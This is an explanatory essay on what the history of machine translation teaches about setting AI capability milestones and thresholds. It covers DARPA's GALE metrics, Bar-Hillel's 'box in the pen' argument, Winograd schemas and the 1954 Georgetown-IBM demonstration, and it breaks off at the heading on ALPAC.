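# What machine translation history teaches about choosing capability milestones

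## What is a capability milestone, and how has machine translation served as one?

A capability milestone is a stated achievement that people treat as a sign of how far machines have come. Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language to another. Hutchins, in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, traces the research to a letter that Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote to the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener in March 1947, when electronic computers had barely appeared. Since then, scientists, funding agencies and companies have repeatedly chosen some level of translation as a milestone.

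AI developers and governments now write milestones for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Many concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Most are only a few years old, and nobody knows how useful they will remain. Machine translation offers a much longer record of people setting milestones, arguing over them and spending money based on them.

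### Milestones, thresholds and red lines

A capability milestone shows what a program can do, such as translate Arabic news into English with 75% accuracy, but by itself it doesn't require anyone to act. It becomes a capability threshold when somebody ties a consequence to it. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA did this in GALE, a translation programme that ran from 2006 to 2011, according to the US standards institute NIST. The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reported that three research teams had to reach 75% accuracy on Arabic and Chinese text in the first year, and that DARPA could drop the worst team or shut down the whole programme.

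A red line is a capability or behaviour that an authority does not permit, or does not permit until stated conditions hold. American health care has one for machine translation, though the rule does not use the term. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a health provider that uses machine translation for a text critical to a patient's rights or benefits to have a qualified human translator review the result. This requirement applies regardless of the program's measured accuracy.

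In AI safety, knowledge of biological weapons can serve as a milestone, a threshold or a red line. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A laboratory that only reports such an ability has recorded a milestone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a related ability as a threshold. A version of its policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) requires the company to upgrade its safeguards once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, proposes a red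 line under which AI systems should refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, however the user phrases them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) warned in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that neither "capability threshold" nor "red line" has a universally accepted meaning, and they had to define their terms before questioning 166 experts. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" for a capability paired with the safeguards that would be adequate for it, while others mean the capability alone. In the survey, a red line was a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, which is stricter than the definition above. The American health rule would not count as a red line under the survey's definition,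 because human review is a safeguard.

### The four parts of a milestone

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test for AI models, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon and support a claim about it. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. When money or safety depends on the result, the claim also has a consequence. A milestone then has four parts: the phenomenon, the task that represents it, the metric with its pass mark, and the consequence of passing.

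GALE is a convenient case because its managers wrote all four down. The property was conveying meaning, which Olive (2006), who managed the programme, gave as the purpose of machine translation in *Language Research at DARPA*. *Rosetta* (Roukos, 2006), an account from the IBM team, describes the task as translating newswire, web postings, broadcast news and broadcast conversation into English, with about 10,000 words of each.

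To measure the result, human editors corrected the machine's English with as few changes as they could until it carried the same meaning as a human translation. (Correction of machine output by a person is known as post-editing.) Evaluators then counted the words that the editors had inserted, deleted, replaced or moved:

accuracy = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of words)

Olive gave the example of a machine-translated sentence about an assassination in the Iraqi city of Baquba. The machine had translated the city's name as "the city of penalty" and garbled the name of the group responsible into a phrase about regulating a base. Correcting the sentence took 11 edits in 33 words, so it scored 67%. Every edit counted equally, so changing "the" to "your" counted as much as restoring the name of the city. The pass mark for the first year was 75% for text and 65% for speech, and both were to rise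 to 95% by the fifth year. Olive put the systems available at the time at 55% for text and 35% for speech.

These figures are less firm than they look. IBM's own staff post-edited 18 of the Arabic news documents and found error rates of 33% to 34% for the three teams, while the official editors had found 19% to 21% in the same machine output. All three teams exceeded 75% accuracy by the official count but would have missed it by IBM's. The sample was small, and the official editors may have been better at finding the fewest edits needed to correct the output. Still, a pass mark means little unless the people who apply it follow a fixed procedure.

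The consequence was milder than the terms allowed. The Spokesman-Review reported that results largely met the first-year targets, and that DARPA kept all three teams and planned to measure them more stringently from then on.

The edit count in GALE was a proxy, a measurement used in place of the thing one cares about. The sample of documents was also a proxy, for whatever military analysts would later need to read. Construct validity, a term that Bean and colleagues take from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score is evidence about the property behind it. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. In their review of 445 benchmarks for language models, only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence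 that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy has the same four parts, but they are harder to define. The underlying concern is the risk of mass casualties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm directly, and so tend to omit external factors such as who the attackers are. Tests are then a second proxy, standing in for the capability. The pass mark is the word "significantly". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only one threshold in the policy, on the speed of AI research, had a reasonably precise number, and it found no explanation of how Anthropic would measure it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*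 (2026) judged threshold definitions across the field to be largely qualitative.

The consequences of reaching a milestone also create opposite incentives. GALE's teams wanted to pass because passing kept them in the programme, so they had every reason to get the best performance from their systems. An AI developer whose model reaches a danger threshold takes on extra work and may have to delay its product. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities therefore cannot assume that a developer will try as hard as a translation team did to get the best performance from its system.

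### Metrics, references and saturation

Post-editing thousands of sentences takes time, so researchers usually score translations automatically with a metric, a rule or program that turns a system's output into a score. Most translation metrics need a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same text. The best-known metric, BLEU, dates from 2002 and counts the word sequences that the machine's translation shares with the reference. Newer learned metrics are models trained to predict the scores human judges would give, and some of these need only the source text and the machine's translation.

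Comparing a machine translation with a human reference makes sense as long as the reference is the better translation. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked this against the records of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare systems on new texts. In some of these comparisons, expert annotators mark errors in both the human reference and the machine entries, so the two can be ranked together. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it came first in none of three, and it ranked eighth of fifteen for English to Spanish. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error. A system that avoids such an error can lose points for differing from the reference.

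Some reference translations are no longer purely human. For its 2026 task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine output, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by automatic methods.

Tests can also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the strongest systems and their scores are near its apparent maximum. If those systems have similar scores further below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new type of model may spread the scores out again. The definition does not depend on human performance, because systems can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

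To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²)

and runs from 0 to 1. Take a test with 10,000 questions, which the formula treats as 100 so that huge tests do not swamp the comparison. If the leader scores 95% and the fifth model 94%, S is about 0.91, in the highest of their five bands. If the fifth model scores 85%, S falls below 0.01. The index measures only the bunching, so a high value can also mean stagnation. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 showed saturation.

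Translation researchers have faced the problem of saturated tests. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) subtitled *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...", and for that year's comparison they chose more complex source texts and had systems translate whole documents. With a saturated test, researchers may still be able to tell that a system has passed a threshold, but not by how much, or whether the next system is more capable.

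### What people have used translation to show

The task has stayed recognisably the same for seventy years, while the property it was supposed to reveal has changed with the person asking.

Machine translation has served, among other things, as evidence of understanding. In *Machine translation over fifty years*, Hutchins (2001) writes that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle, because choosing the right sense of a word can require knowledge of the world. On that view, a machine that translated well would have shown that it had such knowledge as well as skill with languages.

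Translation milestones have also been tied to research funding. In 1952, Leon Dostert of Georgetown University argued that the field needed a demonstration to attract research money. The one he staged with IBM in 1954 did attract it, although Hutchins rates the demonstration's scientific value as small. The terms of the later GALE programme included a translation target.

Another kind of milestone compares machines with people. Bar-Hillel attacked the goal of producing output indistinguishable from human translation, and the committee whose 1966 report nearly ended American funding compared machines with humans on speed, accuracy and cost. The modern version is the claim of human parity, which means that machine output is as good as human translation under some stated test.

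Success in one of these uses doesn't guarantee success in another. The 1954 demonstration attracted funding without showing understanding. In the 1960s, some scientists were content with crude, unrevised translations because they got them quickly, even though the translations were clearly not the work of a human translator.

### Four kinds of system

The methods used for machine translation have changed several times. The periods below are approximate and show when each approach led research. Older systems often stayed in use long afterwards.

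| Period | Approach | How a system works |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to late 1980s | Hand-written rules | People write a bilingual dictionary and rules for grammar and word order, and the program applies them to each sentence. |
| About 1990 to mid-2010s | Statistics from parallel texts | The program estimates from large collections of texts and their translations which words and phrases correspond, then looks for the most probable translation of a new sentence. |
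| Mid-2010s to about 2023 | Neural networks | A network learns from parallel texts to convert a source sentence into numbers and to generate the translation from them, one word or fragment at a time. |
| Since about 2023 | Large language models | A model that has learned to predict the next piece of text, mostly from general writing, translates when a user asks it to. |

The move to statistics began when an IBM group published experiments with Candide, a system that used no rules of grammar or meaning. Hutchins describes statistical methods as the dominant framework in research after 2000. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) marked the arrival of language models in the subtitle of their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "The LLM Era is Here ...".

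Current systems may run a language model many times to translate a single passage. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to produce a series of candidate translations by refinement. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the candidate with the most votes becomes the translation.

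## Why was translation thought to require understanding?

*Intelligent Machinery*, a report the mathematician Alan Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948, proposed five fields where a machine without a body could try out its powers of thought: games such as chess, learning languages, translating them, cryptography and mathematics. Turing thought learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human of the five, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. Games and cryptography needed little contact with the outside world, and to a lesser extent so did translation and mathematics. He therefore expected a machine might translate with very little experience of the things that words refer to. Much of the later argument about machine translation was about whether it could.

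### Translation as code-breaking

Warren Weaver, whose 1947 letter to Wiener began the research, also connected translation with cryptography. In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum sent to some two hundred acquaintances, he told a wartime story about a mathematician who enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague recovered the text almost perfectly, without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the colleague had relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and that some regularities of this kind hold across all languages. If so, one might treat a book in Chinese as an English book written in a "Chinese code".

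The story supports a weaker conclusion than Weaver drew from it. The colleague broke a cipher but did not translate the message. He ended up with a Turkish text that he could not read, and he reported that the attempt had apparently failed.

Weaver knew that words with several meanings were a problem. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and someone who reads a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell which. He proposed widening the slit to show N words on either side. If N is large enough, he argued, the meaning of the middle word becomes clear, so the practical question is how small N can be. A dictionary of every possible phrase would be impractical, because even with a vocabulary of only 2,000 words and two words of context on each side, it could need 2,000⁵ entries, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶. Weaver hoped that statistical studies of meaning would reveal a more practical method. He expected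 it to have a known error rate and to be useful mainly for technical writing, and he was pessimistic about literature.

Wiener had already turned the idea down two years before the memorandum, when he replied to Weaver's first enquiry (Weaver and Wiener, 1947). He feared that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their emotional and international connotations too extensive, for any mechanical method to be promising. He added that even Basic English, a simplified English with a small vocabulary, puts an extra burden on words such as "get". Weaver answered that a machine could store "get up" and "get over" as if they were single words. Two thousand words make four million pairs, which he thought a modern computer could handle. His answer dealt with "get", but not with Wiener's broader worry about vague boundaries and connotations.

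### The box in the pen

The best-known attack on Weaver's solution came from inside the field. Bar-Hillel recalled in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that in June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation. He had already judged in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951) that accurate, fully automatic translation was not achievable in the foreseeable future, because no method existed for choosing among the senses of a word. By 1960 he believed he could come close to proving that it could never be achieved.

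His argument, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is an appendix to the survey and rests on one short sentence: "The box was in the pen." A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and has finally found it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and any reader sees at once that the box is in the playpen. Set out in steps, the argument is:

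1. A correct translation has to choose the playpen sense, because other languages will almost certainly use different words for the two kinds of pen.
2. Readers choose that sense because they know the relative sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens. The surrounding words do not settle it on their own.
3. No computer program or dictionary has this knowledge.
4. Nobody can supply it, because a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to cope with every sentence of this type.
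5. Such sentences occur at least sometimes in the texts that people want translated.
6. So a machine cannot match a qualified human translator unless a person corrects its output.

Bar-Hillel aimed the claim about sizes at Weaver. He accepted that enough context makes a word clear to an intelligent reader, but he thought Weaver had wrongly assumed the same of a computer. His second example was a pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chooses the French word *plume*, a writing pen, because "inkstand" appears nearby will get the first sentence right and the second wrong. Both sentences contain the same words, so a rule that only checks which words are nearby can't tell them apart.

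When Bar-Hillel presented the argument to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could build a system with the necessary knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might one day do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed how.

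Bar-Hillel was equally wary of apparent progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles all but four of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain, and the job looks nearly finished. He thought the remaining words would take many times the effort of all the others, and that programs would still be unable to settle a few percent.

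He recommended pairing a machine with a human post-editor, as he had since 1951. That year he considered a 25-word German sentence with two dictionary translations for each word, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible English versions. But he reported from his own experiments that a post-editor could choose among the options quite easily if the machine had first sorted out the grammar and word order.

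In 1960 Bar-Hillel added that a machine's output should show where the translation was uncertain. Some research groups wanted to print the most common translation of each ambiguous word, which would give smooth text that was right perhaps 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because readers of fluent text would have few clues to where the errors were and might act on one of them. He preferred output that was sometimes clumsy and offered several alternatives, as long as the parts that looked finished were reliable. He did not object to unrevised machine output for readers who did not need high quality.

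### Pronouns as a test

The view that translation requires understanding spread among AI researchers. Wilks (1975) attributed it to Marvin Minsky, among others, and presented his own translation system as understanding its texts in the required sense. Terry Winograd illustrated the view in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974). "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river" look alike in English, but Japanese marks the cook as the buyer and the river as a place, so a translator has to know that rivers do not buy things.

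Winograd's most influential example also began as a translation problem. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, traces it to the first version of Winograd's doctoral thesis, from 1970. In the example, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". English uses "they" in both versions, but French uses *elles* for a group of women and *ils* for a group that includes men, so the translator must work out who "they" are. The correct pronoun is *ils* in the first version, where "they" are the councilmen, and *elles* in the second, where "they" are the women. The French pronoun shows which interpretation the translator chose, so anyone who knows French can check it.

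The version that Winograd published in 1972 has "demonstrators" instead of "the women". This made it clearer whom "they" referred to, but the French pronoun no longer revealed the answer, so the example lost its connection with translation.

Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) describes a program that, instead of translating, answered questions and carried out commands in English in a simulated world of toy blocks. He agreed with Bar-Hillel about the encyclopedia, at least for the time being. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), he called it folly "at this point" to think of giving a program all the knowledge a person brings to a conversation. The blocks world was small enough that he could give the program detailed knowledge of everything in it.

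In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque used Winograd's example as the model for a general test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence of each pair right and so scores 50%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues put human accuracy at around 95% in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They recall that Levesque considered the test harder to game than Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

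Davis, who had written most of the schemas, brought the test back to translation. He found he could convert 33 of the 144 published schemas into sentences whose French translation depends on choosing correctly between *ils* and *elles*.

### How Bar-Hillel's premises held up

Computers passed the English version of the test within a decade. The best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. These systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems, and they didn't need anyone to write an encyclopedia for them.

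When Bar-Hillel argued that nobody could supply the knowledge, he was thinking of facts and rules of inference that people would write down. In 1951 he had mentioned that a machine could also resolve ambiguous words if it had the relative frequencies of word sequences or a "learning" organ. He dismissed the frequencies because German alone would have billions of word pairs, and the learning organ because work on building one was still rudimentary. Statistical translation later relied on frequencies and neural networks on learning, which undermines his premise.

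The premise that no program had the knowledge was true in 1960 and stayed roughly true of translation programs for sixty years. In January 2020, two months after the 90.1% result, Davis (2020) used Google Translate and DeepL to translate 37 pairs of English sentences into French, as a further set of examples for *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*. Google Translate got the pronoun right in both sentences for only three pairs, and DeepL for four. In nearly all the other pairs, the programs used the same pronoun in both sentences, which was right in one and wrong in the other.

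Some of Davis's pairs depend on relative size, as Bar-Hillel's sentence does. In the trophy and suitcase pair, both programs used the masculine pronoun in both sentences, which is right when the trophy is too large but wrong when the suitcase is too small. In the piano and doorway pair, where either the piano is too wide or the doorway is too narrow, DeepL got both sentences right and Google Translate got only one right.

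He, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a similar weakness with a larger test, which they named *The Box is in the Pen* after Bar-Hillel's sentence. Each of its 1,200 items has a Chinese sentence, a sensible English translation and one that conflicts with common sense. Neural translation systems preferred the sensible translation at most about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

Language models do much better on pronouns that depend on context. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested twelve of them. Each model was given two English sentences and a French translation of the first, and had to choose between two French translations of the second. In one item, the speaker has not been to the river for a while and is glad to see "it" again. The French pronoun must be feminine if the French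 text uses *la rivière* for the river, and masculine if it uses *le fleuve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time when the prompt led it through the reasoning step by step. NLLB-200, a conventional neural translation system, scored 64%, although the comparison is inexact because the researchers inferred its choice from the translation it produced.

A model could do well on the river item by linking "it" to the river and matching the gender of the French noun. This requires no information about the size of a river, so the 97% is weaker evidence of world knowledge than a high score on Davis's pairs would be. Bar-Hillel's own sentence has become a poor test because people have been quoting and explaining it since 1960, and the training data of a model trained on the web may include the answer.

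The argument also assumes that a machine must know the sizes of things, which is harder to judge. The language models in the 2019 results may have learned facts about sizes from text, since people write about what fits into what. In that case, Bar-Hillel was right that the translation needs the knowledge, and wrong only about how a machine could get it. Or the models may have found cues in the wording that have little to do with size. Kocijan and colleagues lean towards this second explanation. They call it a mistake to have assumed that resolving pronouns requires common sense just because people seem to use it.

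Both readings probably hold for some sentences. A separate analysis that Kocijan and colleagues cite found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "Repaired" is associated with roofs rather than trees, so a program can answer without understanding what happened. But word associations can't distinguish Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences, and a system has to track what is inside what to get both right.

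Such sentences do sometimes occur, but that is not enough to support Bar-Hillel's conclusion. His standard was the average output of a qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. He admitted that he had no idea how common these sentences are, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. If they are rare enough, a machine could get every one of them wrong and still make fewer errors overall than a person does. To rule that out, he would have needed to know how often they occur and how often human translators make mistakes.

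### Does a good translation prove understanding?

A system that translates well may not understand what it translates, even if translation requires knowledge of the world. Winograd warned of this in 1974 with the example of ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. When someone typed that they were very lonely, ELIZA asked how long they had been very lonely. It had found the words "I am" and copied the rest into a stock question. Given "I am therefore I think", it would have asked "How long have you been therefore you think". People could still be convinced that it understood a great deal. Winograd concluded that a good response may come from a special-purpose trick.

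The philosopher John Searle went further in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), arguing that no output, however good, could establish understanding. He imagined himself in a room with Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows rules about the shapes of the characters and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, but he understands no Chinese. Since a computer also only follows rules about symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

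Searle's example was a program that answers questions about stories, but it is easy to adapt to translation. Suppose the messages come in as Chinese and go out as Hungarian, and the man in the room knows neither language. His translations could be excellent and he would not know what any of them was about. Searle's objection differs from Bar-Hillel's because it assumes there are no mistakes, whereas Bar-Hillel expected a machine without understanding to make mistakes that a reader could point to.

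The main response, known as the systems reply, is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, much as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, because the memorised rules might form a second system in his head that understands Chinese even though the man cannot tell. Comparing translations cannot settle the dispute, since both sides accept that the output is correct.

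The Winograd schemas raised a more practical version of the problem. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, had assumed that a system that solved it would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in the broad sense that Turing had in mind. They now consider both assumptions false. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow type of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

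Their low opinion of AI's common sense was based on models from 2022 and earlier, and today's are far more capable, but their point about evidence still holds. If an object does not fit into a container, it will not fit into a smaller one, and that fact is equally useful for interpreting a pronoun, packing a suitcase or programming a robot. A system that has learned to resolve pronouns may be unable to use the fact for anything else. Success on several unrelated tasks that require the same knowledge is therefore better evidence of understanding than a high score on one, although it would not satisfy Searle.

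### Does a bad translation prove its absence?

Failures are also hard to interpret. In July 2016 Davis found that Google Translate and two competitors translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" into French with the masculine *ils*. The girls are the only people in the sentence, so the mistake has nothing to do with common sense. Davis pointed out that the masculine plural is almost certainly more common in text, since it also covers mixed groups, so it is a reasonable default when a program cannot work out the answer. A program that always defaults to *ils* will fail half of all *ils* and *elles* schemas, even if it has the relevant information about councilmen or demonstrations.

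Sometimes a system doesn't have the information it needs. For example, if "it" refers to a river mentioned in the previous sentence, a program that translates one sentence at a time has to guess the pronoun's gender. A human translator who saw only the second sentence would have to guess too.

A model's score also depends on how testers word the prompt. Ataee and colleagues gave each model the same items with four different prompts. GPT-4o scored 97% with the step-by-step prompt and between 88% and 92% with the other three. The older GPT-4 scored lowest with the step-by-step prompt, at 88%, and between 90% and 95% with the others. Trying to bring out a system's best performance is called elicitation. These results show that no single prompt does this for every model, so a tester who used only one would have underestimated at least one of these two.

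## How did a demonstration win funding in 1954, and how did a report end it in 1966?

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences on punched cards into a computer, which printed them in English. IBM and Georgetown University had built the system together. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins thinks that machine translation has probably never had more widespread or influential publicity than from this demonstration. In 1966, a committee of scientists told the American government that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation, and large-scale funding stopped.

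Leon Dostert proposed the demonstration. He had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials with equipment that IBM donated. He went to the first conference on machine translation in June 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would do more for the field than further theory. He took the idea to IBM's founder, Thomas J. Watson, a friend since the 1930s. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, wrote the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

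The dictionary had 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings, and the grammar had six rules. Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences beforehand. Most were about organic chemistry, with some on general subjects, and the dictionary held only the vocabulary these sentences needed.

Accounts differ on how many sentences the 1954 demonstration included. IBM's press release gave "more than sixty", newspapers and magazines printed only 12 between them, and Garvin listed 49 in a 1967 article. Hutchins combined the press sentences and Garvin's list with 11 more from *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to get 65, or 61 after merging near-duplicates. That fits the press release, but it is a reconstruction of what the system could translate. Because reporters recorded so few sentences, Hutchins suspects that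 the organisers may have cut the demonstration short.

### One sentence through the six rules

Each dictionary entry had one or two English options and up to three codes. One code determined which rule the program applied to the entry. The others were signals for the rules on neighbouring entries. In simplified form, the rules were:

1. If the previous word carries signal 21, swap the two words. (This turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".)
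2. Check the next entry. Signal 221 selects the first English option and 222 the second.
3. Look back for signal 23. If it is there, take the second option and keep the order. If not, take the first option and put it in front of the preceding word.
4. Check the previous word. Signal 241 selects the first option and 242 the second.
5. Look ahead for signal 25. If it is there, take the second option, and otherwise the first.
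6. Print the first option and keep the order.

One of the sentences that journalists liked best was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugyi k radyiusu*. The program split it into 13 entries:

| Entry | English options | Rule | Signals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | 6 | none | "magnitude" |
| ugl- | coal / angle | 2 | 25 | The next entry has 222, so "angle" |
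| -a | of / (blank) | 3 | 222, 25 | No 23 before it, so "of" goes in front of "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | 6 | none | "is determined" |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | 5 | none | The next word has 25, so "the relation" |
| -yem | by / (blank) | 3 | none | No 23, so "by" goes in front |
| dlyin- | length | 6 | none | "length" |
| -i | of / (blank) | 3 | 25 | No 23, so "of" goes in front |
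| dug- | arc | 6 | none | "arc" |
| -yi | of / (blank) | 3 | 25 | No 23, so "of" goes in front |
| k | to / for | 2 | 23 | The next entry has 221, so "to" |
| radyius- | radius | 6 | 221 | "radius" |
| -u | to / (blank) | 3 | none | *k* has 23, so blank |

The printed result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program needed only the word's ending to decide whether *ugl* meant coal or angle, although *Newsweek* credited rules of context and syntax. Russian has separate words for the two, spelled *uglya* and *ugla* in the grammatical case used here. Bar-Hillel's "pen" is spelled the same in both senses, so no rule of this kind could have chosen between them.

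Other codes worked only because Garvin knew the sentences in advance. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and rule 4 chose between the two by checking the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the signal for "appears", because in his sentence Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. A sentence in which Vladimir *is* something, such as a director, would also have been translated with "appears". In another sentence the subject of the verb is "science", but Garvin put the signal on "compounds" because it was next to the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

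He doesn't consider the whole demonstration a fraud. With a larger dictionary, the rules could have handled many more chemistry sentences of the same pattern, such as "They produce X out of Y". But the sentences on general subjects depended on codes that Garvin wrote specifically for them. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause.

### What the newspapers reported

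Earlier researchers had only simulated translation on paper or with punched cards. The demonstration showed for the first time that a commercial computer could look up words, use neighbouring entries to choose between two translations, and rearrange the result. But the demonstration used only sentences that the system's designers had already seen. It also had no metric or pass mark, so the audience had to judge for itself what the good English output meant.

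Almost all the reports mentioned the 250 words and six rules and gave the impression that only more of the same was needed. The *New York Times* wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, IBM and Georgetown expected "brains" that could translate all languages within a few years. The *New York Herald Tribune* predicted that the machine would one day cope with text about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. Hutchins did not find that example in any other report and thinks the journalist made it up.

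Dostert was partly responsible for the optimism. He called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, but he also told reporters to expect practical systems within three to five years. The press release warned that even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but very few newspapers printed the warning.

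Other researchers in the field objected to learning of the work from newspapers and to the public display of an obviously incomplete system. They also thought some of the output was not really translation, because the designers had in effect stored those sentences whole.

### The money that followed

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's, gave Georgetown the research money he had hoped for, through the National Science Foundation. Hutchins puts the funding at about $400,000 over three years, followed by nearly $1.5 million, and describes it as the immediate result of the demonstration.

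The list of grants that ALPAC compiled suggests a slower response. Georgetown's first entry, a grant of $100,000 that included $65,000 from the CIA, is dated 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The list also shows the Navy funding machine translation from 1953, so some federal support predated the demonstration. But Air Force spending later rose from $400,000 in the 1956 fiscal year to $1.5 million in 1959. American officials were already worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities, so some of this money might have come without the demonstration.

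Georgetown used its grants to assemble more than twenty researchers, for a time the largest machine translation group in the country. They spent a few months studying the 1954 codes and then abandoned them. Dostert let four teams compete with different methods, and none continued the approach that had won the funding.

The news also reached the Soviet Union, where the authorities had begun to lift restrictions on computing research after Stalin's death in 1953. Dmitrij Panov, who directed the Institute of Scientific Information, apparently saw a demonstration at IBM in early 1954. That October he wrote a survey of machine translation's prospects, which persuaded the KGB to support research at a computing institute in Moscow. By 1956 the institute had a prototype that translated English into Russian, with 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones. The prototype was nearly as modest as the American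 system, but its dictionary recorded whether a word was a noun, verb or adjective. Hutchins considers this the most important difference, because it allowed the Soviet researchers to extend their system to new subjects.

### What ALPAC had to decide

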